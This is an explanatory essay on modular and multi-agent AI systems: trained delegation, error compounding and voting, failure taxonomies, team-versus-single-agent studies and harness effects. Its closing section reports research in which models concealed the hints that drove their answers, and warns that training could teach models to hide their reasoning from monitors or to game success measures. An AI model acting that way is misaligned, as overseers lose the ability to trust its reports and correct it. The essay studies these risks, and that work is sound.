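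Nvidia's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a vision-language model that runs 10 times a second and a faster part that produces movements 120 times a second. Nvidia first trained the two together. In the next version, N1.5, it froze the vision-language model and trained the rest. Nvidia said this preserved the model's understanding of language. End-to-end training can damage a part that already works, so a developer may choose to freeze it.

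Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a more ambitious version of jointly trained modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design has six:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- A world model predicts what would happen after an imagined action.
- A cost module scores how undesirable a state is.
- An actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
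- A short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- A configurator adjusts the other five for the task at hand.

The division resembles MAP's, with the world model as the Predictor and the cost module as the Evaluator. MAP's modules exchange text and keep their weights fixed, whereas LeCun wanted training errors to pass between modules as they do in Helix. He made one exception, for safety. Part of the cost module contains basic drives that the designers set and that training can't change, so the agent can't learn different ones.

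LeCun's paper was a position paper with no experiments on the complete design. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, that works on world models. Separate but jointly trained parts have had a more direct commercial test in cars and robots.

### Learning to delegate

In most of the agent systems described so far, people wrote the rules for delegation. Anthropic told its lead agent how many subagents to use for a simple question and how many for a complex one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trained a model, Kimi K2.5, to make such decisions. When Moonshot launched the model in early 2026, it advertised a swarm of up to 100 subagents "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows".

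*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning to decide whether and when to divide a task, and what kinds of subagent to create. The subagents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and their weights stay frozen. The orchestrator treats their answers as outside information, much as MRKL's router treated a calculator's output.

Moonshot froze the subagents for two reasons. The first is that credit is hard to assign. Suppose ten subagents each look up two train operators' refund rules and the final report is wrong. Nine of them may have done perfect work, and penalising all ten would train those nine away from it. A subagent's mistake can also go unnoticed when the final report is correct. The second reason is that training becomes unstable if the orchestrator has to adapt to subagents that are changing at the same time.

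Rewarding only correct answers didn't work well enough either, because the orchestrator tended to give up on delegation and do everything itself. Moonshot therefore added two terms to the reward:

reward = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Alone, it would encourage the orchestrator to start dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so the reward eventually depends only on the quality of the result.

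It also limits the number of critical steps, a measure of how long a task takes when subagents work side by side. At each stage, only the slowest subagent counts:

critical steps = Σₜ (main agent's steps at stage t + steps of the slowest subagent at stage t)

If the main agent takes one step to start four subagents, which then take 12, 9, 15 and 10 steps, the stage has 1 + 15 = 16 critical steps, although the agents take 47 steps in total. Splitting the 15-step job between two subagents would reduce the number of critical steps, but starting a fifth subagent on something else would not. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly. It gives the orchestrator no reason to save computation, because it counts only the 16 steps the customer waits for, not all 47 that somebody pays for.

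People still designed the arrangement that the orchestrator learned to use. They chose to put subagents under a single orchestrator, wrote the tools for creating them, and selected training tasks too large for one agent to finish within its limits.

The table below gives Moonshot's own results. The middle column shows K2.5 working alone with a simple method that discards old text when its context fills up.

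| Test | K2.5 alone (%) | Alone, discarding old context (%) | Swarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | Not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm test | 41.6 | Not reported | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, the swarm scores 3.5 percentage points higher than a single agent that discards old context. Moonshot emphasises a rise of 17.8 points, but discarding old context gives a single agent 14.3 of them. Moonshot also wrote the tasks in its in-house test to reward parallel work, so that test favours the swarm. The gain in speed is more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage grew as the required accuracy rose. None of these comparisons includes a swarm led by an untrained orchestrator, so they don't show how much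 the training contributed.

An independent test casts some doubt on how well the learned skill transfers. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, all with the same framework and pool of subagents. Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth with an average score of 32.81, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.49. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. K2.5 seems to have learned how to run subagents in parallel more thoroughly than it learned when doing so helps.

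The test differed from K2.5's training, however. Moonshot had trained K2.5 to direct copies of its earlier versions, but here it had to direct six smaller models from six other companies. Gao and colleagues also hid part of each task from the orchestrator and didn't let it use tools itself. K2.5 still came second on two of the eight kinds of task, finding the causes of software failures and completing a treasure hunt that needed two types of subagent.

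Few developers disclose whether they train delegation. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of trained delegation, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe how Codex and Claude Code run parallel agents without saying whether they trained the coordination. Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which one to choose, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. In a collection of 84 works, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method aimed explicitly at deciding when to stop, although declaring a task finished too early was the second most common error in Magentic-One's logs.

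Other researchers train the whole team together. In *s³* (2026), the agents share one reward and can send each other messages, so training can shape how they communicate as well as how they divide the work. On one kind of task, about 155,000 teams exchanged 1.07 million messages, about seven per team. Some agents broadcast to everyone, some wrote to particular teammates and some sent nothing. A shared reward brings back the credit problem that Moonshot avoided, because an agent that did nothing useful is still rewarded when its team succeeds.

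Moonshot's next major model supports Sutton's argument better than anything in the swarm results. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports that K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with a million-token context and no context management. The announcement mentions no swarm for that test. K2.5's swarm had scored 78.4% about five months earlier, so a larger model with a longer context beat it by 12 points, apparently on its own. Moonshot still sells the swarm, which now runs on K3 with up to 300 subagents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* promotes it mainly for large searches, where it shortens the wait.

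Moonshot also warns in the K3 announcement that, because it trained the model for long, difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. The company advises developers who need firm boundaries to write stricter instructions in the prompt or in a file the model reads. This bears on the case for keeping interfaces because such instructions, like the £120 limit in the booking agent's context, work only if the model follows them.

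## How errors spread, and whether dividing the work pays

An agent that ignores an instruction or misreads a result once in a hundred steps sounds reliable, but a long task gives it many chances to fail. Suppose each of s steps succeeds with probability p, the steps fail independently, and a single mistake ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability pˢ:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

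Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 90%, but the chance falls back to 37% if the task has 1,000 steps. The formula underestimates the chance of success when an agent can notice and undo its mistakes. If the booking agent searches for the wrong date, it can correct the mistake with one extra call, but if it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date, the traveller loses the fare.

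Voting is a simple way to stop errors from accumulating. Three model calls answer the same question, and the harness takes the answer that at least two of them give. If each call is right 90% of the time and the calls fail independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Voting on every step can be much more reliable than voting only on the final result. In a chain of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, taking the majority of three votes on every step raises the reliability of each step to 99.97% and that of the whole chain to 97%. Running the whole chain three times and voting on the final results takes just as many calls. But each run succeeds only 37% of the time, and at least two of the three succeed only 30% of the time, so this is worse than running the chain once. This is a good argument for dividing work into small pieces,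 because a vote on a small piece can correct a mistake before anything depends on it.

The independence assumption usually fails in real systems. Three calls to one model may all misread a confusing fare table in the same way, and a checker can miss an error for the same reason the module made it. If half of the errors in the example above are common to every call, three votes give the right answer only about 94% of the time, and even a thousand votes can't do better than 95%.

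### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, most of them at the AI lab of the IT services company Cognizant, took this reasoning to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap model with no reasoning training.

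MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. The harness starts a new model call and gives it a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards the answer if it is in the wrong format or reaches a limit of 750 tokens.
4. The harness repeats these steps until one answer has three more votes than any other.
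5. It passes the winning move and position to the calls that will choose the next move. Everything else disappears from the context.

If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability:

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Assuming that all wrong calls give the same answer is the worst case, because different wrong answers split the vote. The table shows the formula's results for a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves.

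| Lead required | Chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes only about three times as much computation as making one call per move, because the first three calls nearly always agree. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Having each call plan more moves would soon take much more computation, because calls count as votes for the same answer only if their whole sequences match. By the paper's formula, a model that gets 99% of moves right needs about 2.7 times as much computation when each call plans 100 moves as when each plans one, and about 23,000 times as much when each call plans 1,000.

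Discarding overlong or malformed answers helped mainly by making the remaining errors more independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were too rare to change the average much. When Meyerson and colleagues instead allowed long answers and repaired malformed ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than they would have been if errors were independent. They think that a model giving such answers has usually become confused, and that some positions confuse it repeatedly; one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

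A malformed answer in MAKER requires only one more cheap call, but in many other systems it does much more damage. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must list, in a fixed format, the agents it wants to recruit. With a 14-billion-parameter model, formatting problems caused 53% of AgentVerse's failures on one knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test.

MAKER could succeed because the researchers already knew how to solve the puzzle and put the strategy in each prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Each call also needed only the current position and the last move, so leaving out the earlier moves did no harm. A known strategy isn't enough by itself, since the reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* failed on long puzzles even when their prompts contained the algorithm.

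The steps were also easy to check. Under the strategy, each position has exactly one correct next move, so the harness could count votes by looking for identical answers. The researchers could work out the correct moves themselves, so before the full run they tested several models on a sample of moves to find out which would be cheapest and how large a voting lead to require. Few commercial tasks have all these advantages. Three good replies to a refund request will rarely match word for word, and a company can't measure a step's error rate if nobody knows the right answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but that model could make mistakes too.

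The result is also little evidence for or against dividing an agent into a planner, a memory and a critic, because all of MAKER's calls do the same job and so fail the function test for modules. The experiment is evidence for short contexts and frequent correction, but it doesn't show how well a system would do if it had to find the strategy and the steps itself.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

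Most multi-agent systems have no unique right answer to vote on at each step, and their errors are more varied. Cemri and others published the best-known catalogue of these errors, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they read more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and developed their categories from the traces instead of starting with a fixed list. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

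To test whether the definitions were clear, three people labelled 15 of the traces independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if guessing would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that the labellers agreed 94% of the time. The researchers also built a tool that uses a language model to label traces, so that they could cover more of them.

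| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | An agent ignores another's findings or doesn't ask about an unclear request |
| Verification | 21.30% | Nobody checks the output properly |

The shares differ somewhat between versions of the study. They measure how failures divide among the groups, not how often the systems fail, and they don't show that a single agent would have done better. A single agent can also disobey instructions, repeat a step or skip a check, so only the middle group clearly comes from dividing the work.

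*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes poor verification in a system that estimates probabilities. Its agents worked in sequence, each using the previous one's output. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the system produced a confident probability with little evidence to support it. More checking would have helped there. In another case from the paper, agents criticised each other's estimates, and this checking led the one with the correct minority view to give it up.

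MAST may also fit some newer products badly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of the 14 failures, including loss of conversation history, depend on a shared process and don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context. Agents that work for different people can also fail in ways MAST doesn't list. For example, a traveller's agent might never discover that a train operator's agent can pay for a taxi.

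### One agent against four kinds of team

Finding out whether a team is worth having requires running a single agent on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Google and MIT, did this on an unusually large scale. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tests, using nine models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One older Claude model was no longer available for two of the tests, which left 260 combinations of model, design and test.

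| Design | How it works | Average turns per task | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model in a loop | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate in rounds until they agree | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 27.7 | 4.4 |
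| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also message each other | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools, task prompts and maximum number of iterations, so an agent in a team got fewer iterations than an agent working alone. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every design. The next table gives average success rates for a single agent and two kinds of team.

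| Test | Single agent (% solved) | Independent (% solved) | Centralized (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's research) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Terminal-Bench (jobs on a command line) | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
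| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 63 | 56 | 62 |

Teams did far better than a single agent on the financial research. A question about a merger, for instance, splits naturally into regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations. Three agents can investigate these in parallel, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. A single agent looked into one source after another and covered less. The centralized team beat the single agent by 28 percentage points, a relative gain of 80.8%, which is the paper's headline figure.

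On the PlanCraft test, by contrast, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Only the third agent did anything useful, because looking up the recipe takes one instant step and every agent can already see the inventory.

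The results on the other tests were much closer. Decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on BrowseComp-Plus (35% against 32%) and Workbench (66% against 63%). No team beat the single agent at fixing software, although the three designs whose agents communicate came within three percentage points. Averaged over every test and design, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely between tests.

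### What the scaling study leaves uncertain

This study matched budgets at 4,800 tokens, but actual token use may have been less equal. Kim and colleagues report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralized team. The two had almost the same overall success rate, so the centralized team must have used about three times as many tokens per task, perhaps because the matched budget covers only reasoning and leaves out messages between agents. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against dividing the work there, but the extra tokens may explain part of their gains on financial research.

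Readers can easily misunderstand the error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams. It doesn't mean that these teams failed 17 times as often. That would be impossible, since a single agent already failed about 53% of the time. The number is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The paper also defines a simpler measure:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

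Independent teams failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times the baseline rate of 53.4%. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams in general. In their full statistical analysis, the larger trace-based number had no significant effect of its own on success.

There is still good evidence that checking agents' answers before combining them helps. Centralized teams left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Independent teams did no better than single agents on this measure, because nothing compared their answers before the final step joined them. That step didn't take a vote either, so their poor results aren't evidence against voting. More communication also led to coordination failures, such as two agents misunderstanding who was doing what. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

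The study's most quoted finding is that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks in a test. Kim and colleagues call this threshold their most robust result, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that. The result that best survives their strictest corrections is that success rates are higher on tests where a single agent does well, which is to be expected. The evidence for a threshold is a separate result, that extra agents help less on those tests. It is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004) but only suggestive after a correction for testing many factors at once.

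The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each case used only 20 tasks. A team may not help even when a single agent does poorly. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent solved only 34% of tasks, and a centralized team solved fewer.

The study also suggests limits on useful team size. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, while decentralized teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with seven for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found something similar in web application development, where tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, although the total kept rising as teams grew.

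On BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models did better with strong subagents than with a strong orchestrator, in all three model families. With Claude models, a weak orchestrator directing strong subagents scored 42%, against 32% when every agent was strong. These results go against the common practice of making the best model the lead agent, but they come from a single test.

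Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every model and design, so a company that spent months improving its own team of agents might get better results. Newer models may also coordinate better, though a single agent using one will more often exceed the 45% threshold.

### Equal budgets

Anthropic's 90.2% figure for its Research feature doesn't show whether a team would beat a single agent that could use just as many tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) made this comparison with models from several families, on questions that require combining several facts. With equal reasoning budgets, the single agent consistently matched or outperformed the teams.

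The paper explains this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be everything a subagent has read, M the message it sends on, and Y the correct answer. If M depends only on X, then:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here I(Y; M) measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the answer. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so a lead agent that sees only the summary has at most as much information as an agent that reads the original. But the theorem is about the information available to a perfect reader, and a real model may miss a crucial sentence in 200 pages that it would easily find in a one-page summary. The paper therefore predicts that teams will do better when a long or noisy context makes a single agent worse at using what it has read.

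The outcome also depends on what counts towards the token budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, counts every message twice, since one agent has to write it and another has to read it. If ten subagents share 100,000 tokens and each sends a report of 1,000 tokens, writing and reading the reports uses 20,000 tokens, and each subagent has 8,000 left for its own work. The lead agent's context also limits the number of reports, since a context of W tokens has room for at most W/m reports of m tokens each.

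*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compares the token-budget rules that different researchers have used. In the multi-hop study, each agent got a fixed share of the budget and couldn't use tokens that a teammate had left over, which put the team at a disadvantage. But the study also favored the team by not fully counting the tokens used to plan the work and combine the answers. The newer paper proposes a shared pool of tokens that covers every component, with a ceiling that the software enforces on each run.

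Much of the other evidence concerns debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The natural baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers sampled from the model. *PACE* (2026) summarises several comparisons of the two. One covered 23 models in 5,500 runs and found that debate often tied with majority voting or did worse when both could generate the same amount of text. In another, voting among a single model's answers did at least as well as debate in 93% of settings. A third found that reaching consensus took 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having one model correct itself, with no gain in accuracy. So when debate does beat a single answer, the improvement probably comes more from the extra attempts than from the discussion.

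Some results point the other way. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divided each method's score by the number of tokens it used:

efficiency = score / (average tokens / 1,000)

A single agent was the most efficient at answering factual and common-sense questions. Teams were more efficient at writing stories and avoiding stereotypes, especially when every agent was told to be curious. Efficiency here means score per token, so if a single agent scores 60 with 1,000 tokens, a team that uses 2,000 has to score more than 120 to be more efficient. Some of the teams' gain may have come from the instruction to be curious. Stories also have no single right answer, so researchers have to decide what counts as a good one, and several agents may add variety that is useful in a story but not in a factual answer.

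Equal-budget tests measure what dividing the work adds, but a buyer may care more about the result. A law firm might pay for 15 times as many tokens if a team of agents finds a document that a single agent would miss. It should still ask whether a single agent with the same token budget as the team would have found the document too.

### How much the harness can change

A single model's score can also change greatly while the number of agents stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model in two harnesses.

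The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
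|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, a gap of 37 percentage points. At high reasoning effort in both, the gap was 45 points. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games that Astra solved in both, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

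OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations. The figure is OpenAI's own, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make it easy to believe.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is meaningless. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its first article did the same.

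Comparisons between single agents and teams can go wrong in the same way. A new multi-agent product usually changes how the system stores, compresses and passes on context, as well as the number of agents. If the old single agent kept losing its earlier reasoning, part of the team's apparent advantage may come from better context management, which the single agent could have had too.

MAKER succeeded while discarding almost everything after each move, so Astra's results also look like the reverse of MAKER's. The difference comes from the task. In Tower of Hanoi, the current position and a known strategy fully determine the next move, so earlier reasoning is useless. A player in an unfamiliar game has nothing more valuable than its conclusions about the rules, and it may not be able to work them out again from one screen.

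### Which tasks gain from division

The clearest sign that dividing a task will help is that its parts barely depend on each other. Looking up the refund rules of 20 train operators is one such task, and so is Finance Agent, the financial research task that Kim and colleagues tested. Complexity is a much poorer guide. Finance Agent and PlanCraft had almost the same complexity scores in their study, 0.41 and 0.42, but teams did far better than a single agent on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

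Whether dividing the work improves accuracy also depends on how much material there is. Suppose an agent that reads one operator's conditions in a fresh context gets the rule right 95% of the time, but an agent that has already read 19 others gets it right only 85% of the time. If a subagent's report preserves the important details 97% of the time, the divided system gets the rule right in 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 92% of cases, better than the single agent's 85%. For the Leeds booking, where all the trains fit easily into one context, a fresh context might raise accuracy only from 95% to 96%. With the same reporting loss, the divided system would be right 93% of the time, worse than the single agent's 95%.

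Dividing the work is more attractive when each part can be checked reliably, because the system can correct a mistake before it spreads. The check can be a vote if there is one right answer, or a test if somebody can write one. Room for improvement also matters, although the 45% figure is too uncertain to use as a strict cut-off. If a single agent already succeeds 90% of the time, even a perfect team can add only 10 percentage points, and its messages will use extra compute on every task.

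The effect of the number of tools is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams suffer on tasks with many tools, because coordination takes effort that an agent needs for choosing and using them. But decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench, the test with the most tools, and centralized teams did badly on Terminal-Bench, which had only two.

A team of agents can be worth using for its speed, even if it is no more accurate than a single agent. A traveller stranded at a station may be willing to pay for a team to read 20 operators' rules at the same time, while someone planning next month's holiday can wait for one agent to read them all.

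## Reading and tracing what a modular system does

A team that reads 20 operators' rules at the same time also leaves 20 sets of searches, notes and reports behind. Supporters of modular agents see this record as an advantage, because people can read it to find out how the system reached its answer. Their argument that such agents are easier to oversee has three premises:

1. The modules exchange messages that people can read.
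2. Those messages show what drives the system's behaviour.
3. When the system fails, people can trace the failure to the module that caused it.

### The case for readable parts

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built around a language model are safer than systems trained entirely by reinforcement learning, partly because such agents keep their beliefs, goals and plans as sentences in a file. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. A program records what each resident observes, then has GPT-3.5 pick out the important memories and write a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, spends a day asking his neighbours to vote for him in a local election, and anyone could find the goal behind this by reading his file.

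Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that people can read an agent's plans but not the language model's neural computation that produces them, and that the same is true of human beings. They expect readable plans to make a dangerous agent much easier to detect and disable, even if a less capable AI does the checking. In one illustrative calculation, they therefore put the chance that an AI's attempts to gain power would permanently disempower humanity at 4%, down from an earlier estimate of 40%. The 4% figure is their judgement, not an experimental result.

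*The spectrum* (2022), from the machine learning lab Ought, makes a related case about how to train systems. It contrasts supervising outcomes, where a system gets feedback only on its final results, with supervising process, where people understand and judge each step. If someone asked whether iron supplements would help them, a process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's participants, design and risk of bias, discard the weak studies and combine the rest. Ought built its research assistant, Elicit, on this principle.

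Ought gave two reasons for supervising a system's steps rather than its results. Some results arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years. And a system that learns from results may eventually learn to game the measure of success instead of doing the job. Supervising the steps gives people a reason to trust an answer before they can see how it turns out, just as engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

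Some evidence for this comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained to grade every step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained only on final answers. OpenAI didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. The result also supports checking intermediate work more than it supports separate modules, since one model can write all the steps. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, a later version of the idea is called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It rewards an action for how good an overseer expects it to be, not for what happens afterwards.

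Ought also described how readable parts can become unreadable. A company might divide a task sensibly and then train all the parts together to improve the final score. The score would probably go up, but each part would drift from the job its designers gave it. For example, MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts how it will change and a third that evaluates it. Training only requires the three networks to work well together, so their internal states need not correspond to anything on the board, even though the second network looks like a model of the game that a person could inspect. Ought expected strong commercial pressure to train systems this way.

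### Messages that people can't read

The parts of Waymo's driving model and Figure's Helix already exchange vectors that people can't read. Most language-model agents still exchange text, which is a slow way for two neural networks to communicate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to choosing a token, takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, nearly 4,000 times as many. Writing text discards nearly all of this, though much of it may be useless to another model.

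Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, had one model pass its activations directly to another. They paused model B partway through its computation, combined its activations with those of model A, and let B continue from the result:

new activations of B = f(activations of A, activations of B)

This improved results by up to 27% over exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the computation. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents also reasoned in vectors and shared their stored computation. The paper reports up to 14.6% higher accuracy than text-based teams, 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and about four times the speed.

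Both sets of figures come from the methods' own developers, and the highest gains are best cases. The methods also require access to each model's internals, so a company that rents models from several vendors can't use them. The savings give a company that runs its own models a reason to adopt them, so keeping messages readable is a design choice that may cost money.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

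A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. In 2023, Turpin and others tested this by adding a bias to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did not find this result very persuasive. They replied that an agent's prompts wouldn't contain such biases, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same errors when they tried similar prompts.

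Their first reply doesn't suit modular agents well, because one module's output is often part of another's prompt. If a planner writes "I think the 08:45 is best", the checker receives the kind of suggestion that Turpin and others used. Web pages and customers' messages can also contain suggestions.

Later experiments with stronger models weaken the second reply. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. They then measured how often the model admitted using it:

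faithfulness = P(reasoning mentions the hint | the hint changed the answer)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the real cause.

Another way to test faithfulness is to alter the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and others cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the text. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and on most of them larger models relied on their written reasoning less.

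Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to an overseer. About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). On a hard enough task, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so some of what it is doing must appear in the text. A monitor may then notice a plan to cheat on a test even if the text leaves out other influences. Monitorability is the extent to which someone can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and the researchers warned that it is fragile. More training on final results could make the text harder to understand, training the text to look good could teach a model to hide things, and newer designs might reason in vectors instead of text. They recommended that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models.

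In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. If a model's private reasoning becomes less informative, people overseeing an agent built on that model have to rely more on the messages between the agent's modules.

Those messages can reveal more than private reasoning does. If the harness sends the booking module a message listing only two trains and a total of £103, a person who reads it sees everything the planner passed on. The planner's other thoughts can affect the booking only through that message. A chain of thought offers no such guarantee, because the model can write down one reason and act on another. A reader can also edit the message and rerun the booking module to see whether the booking changes.

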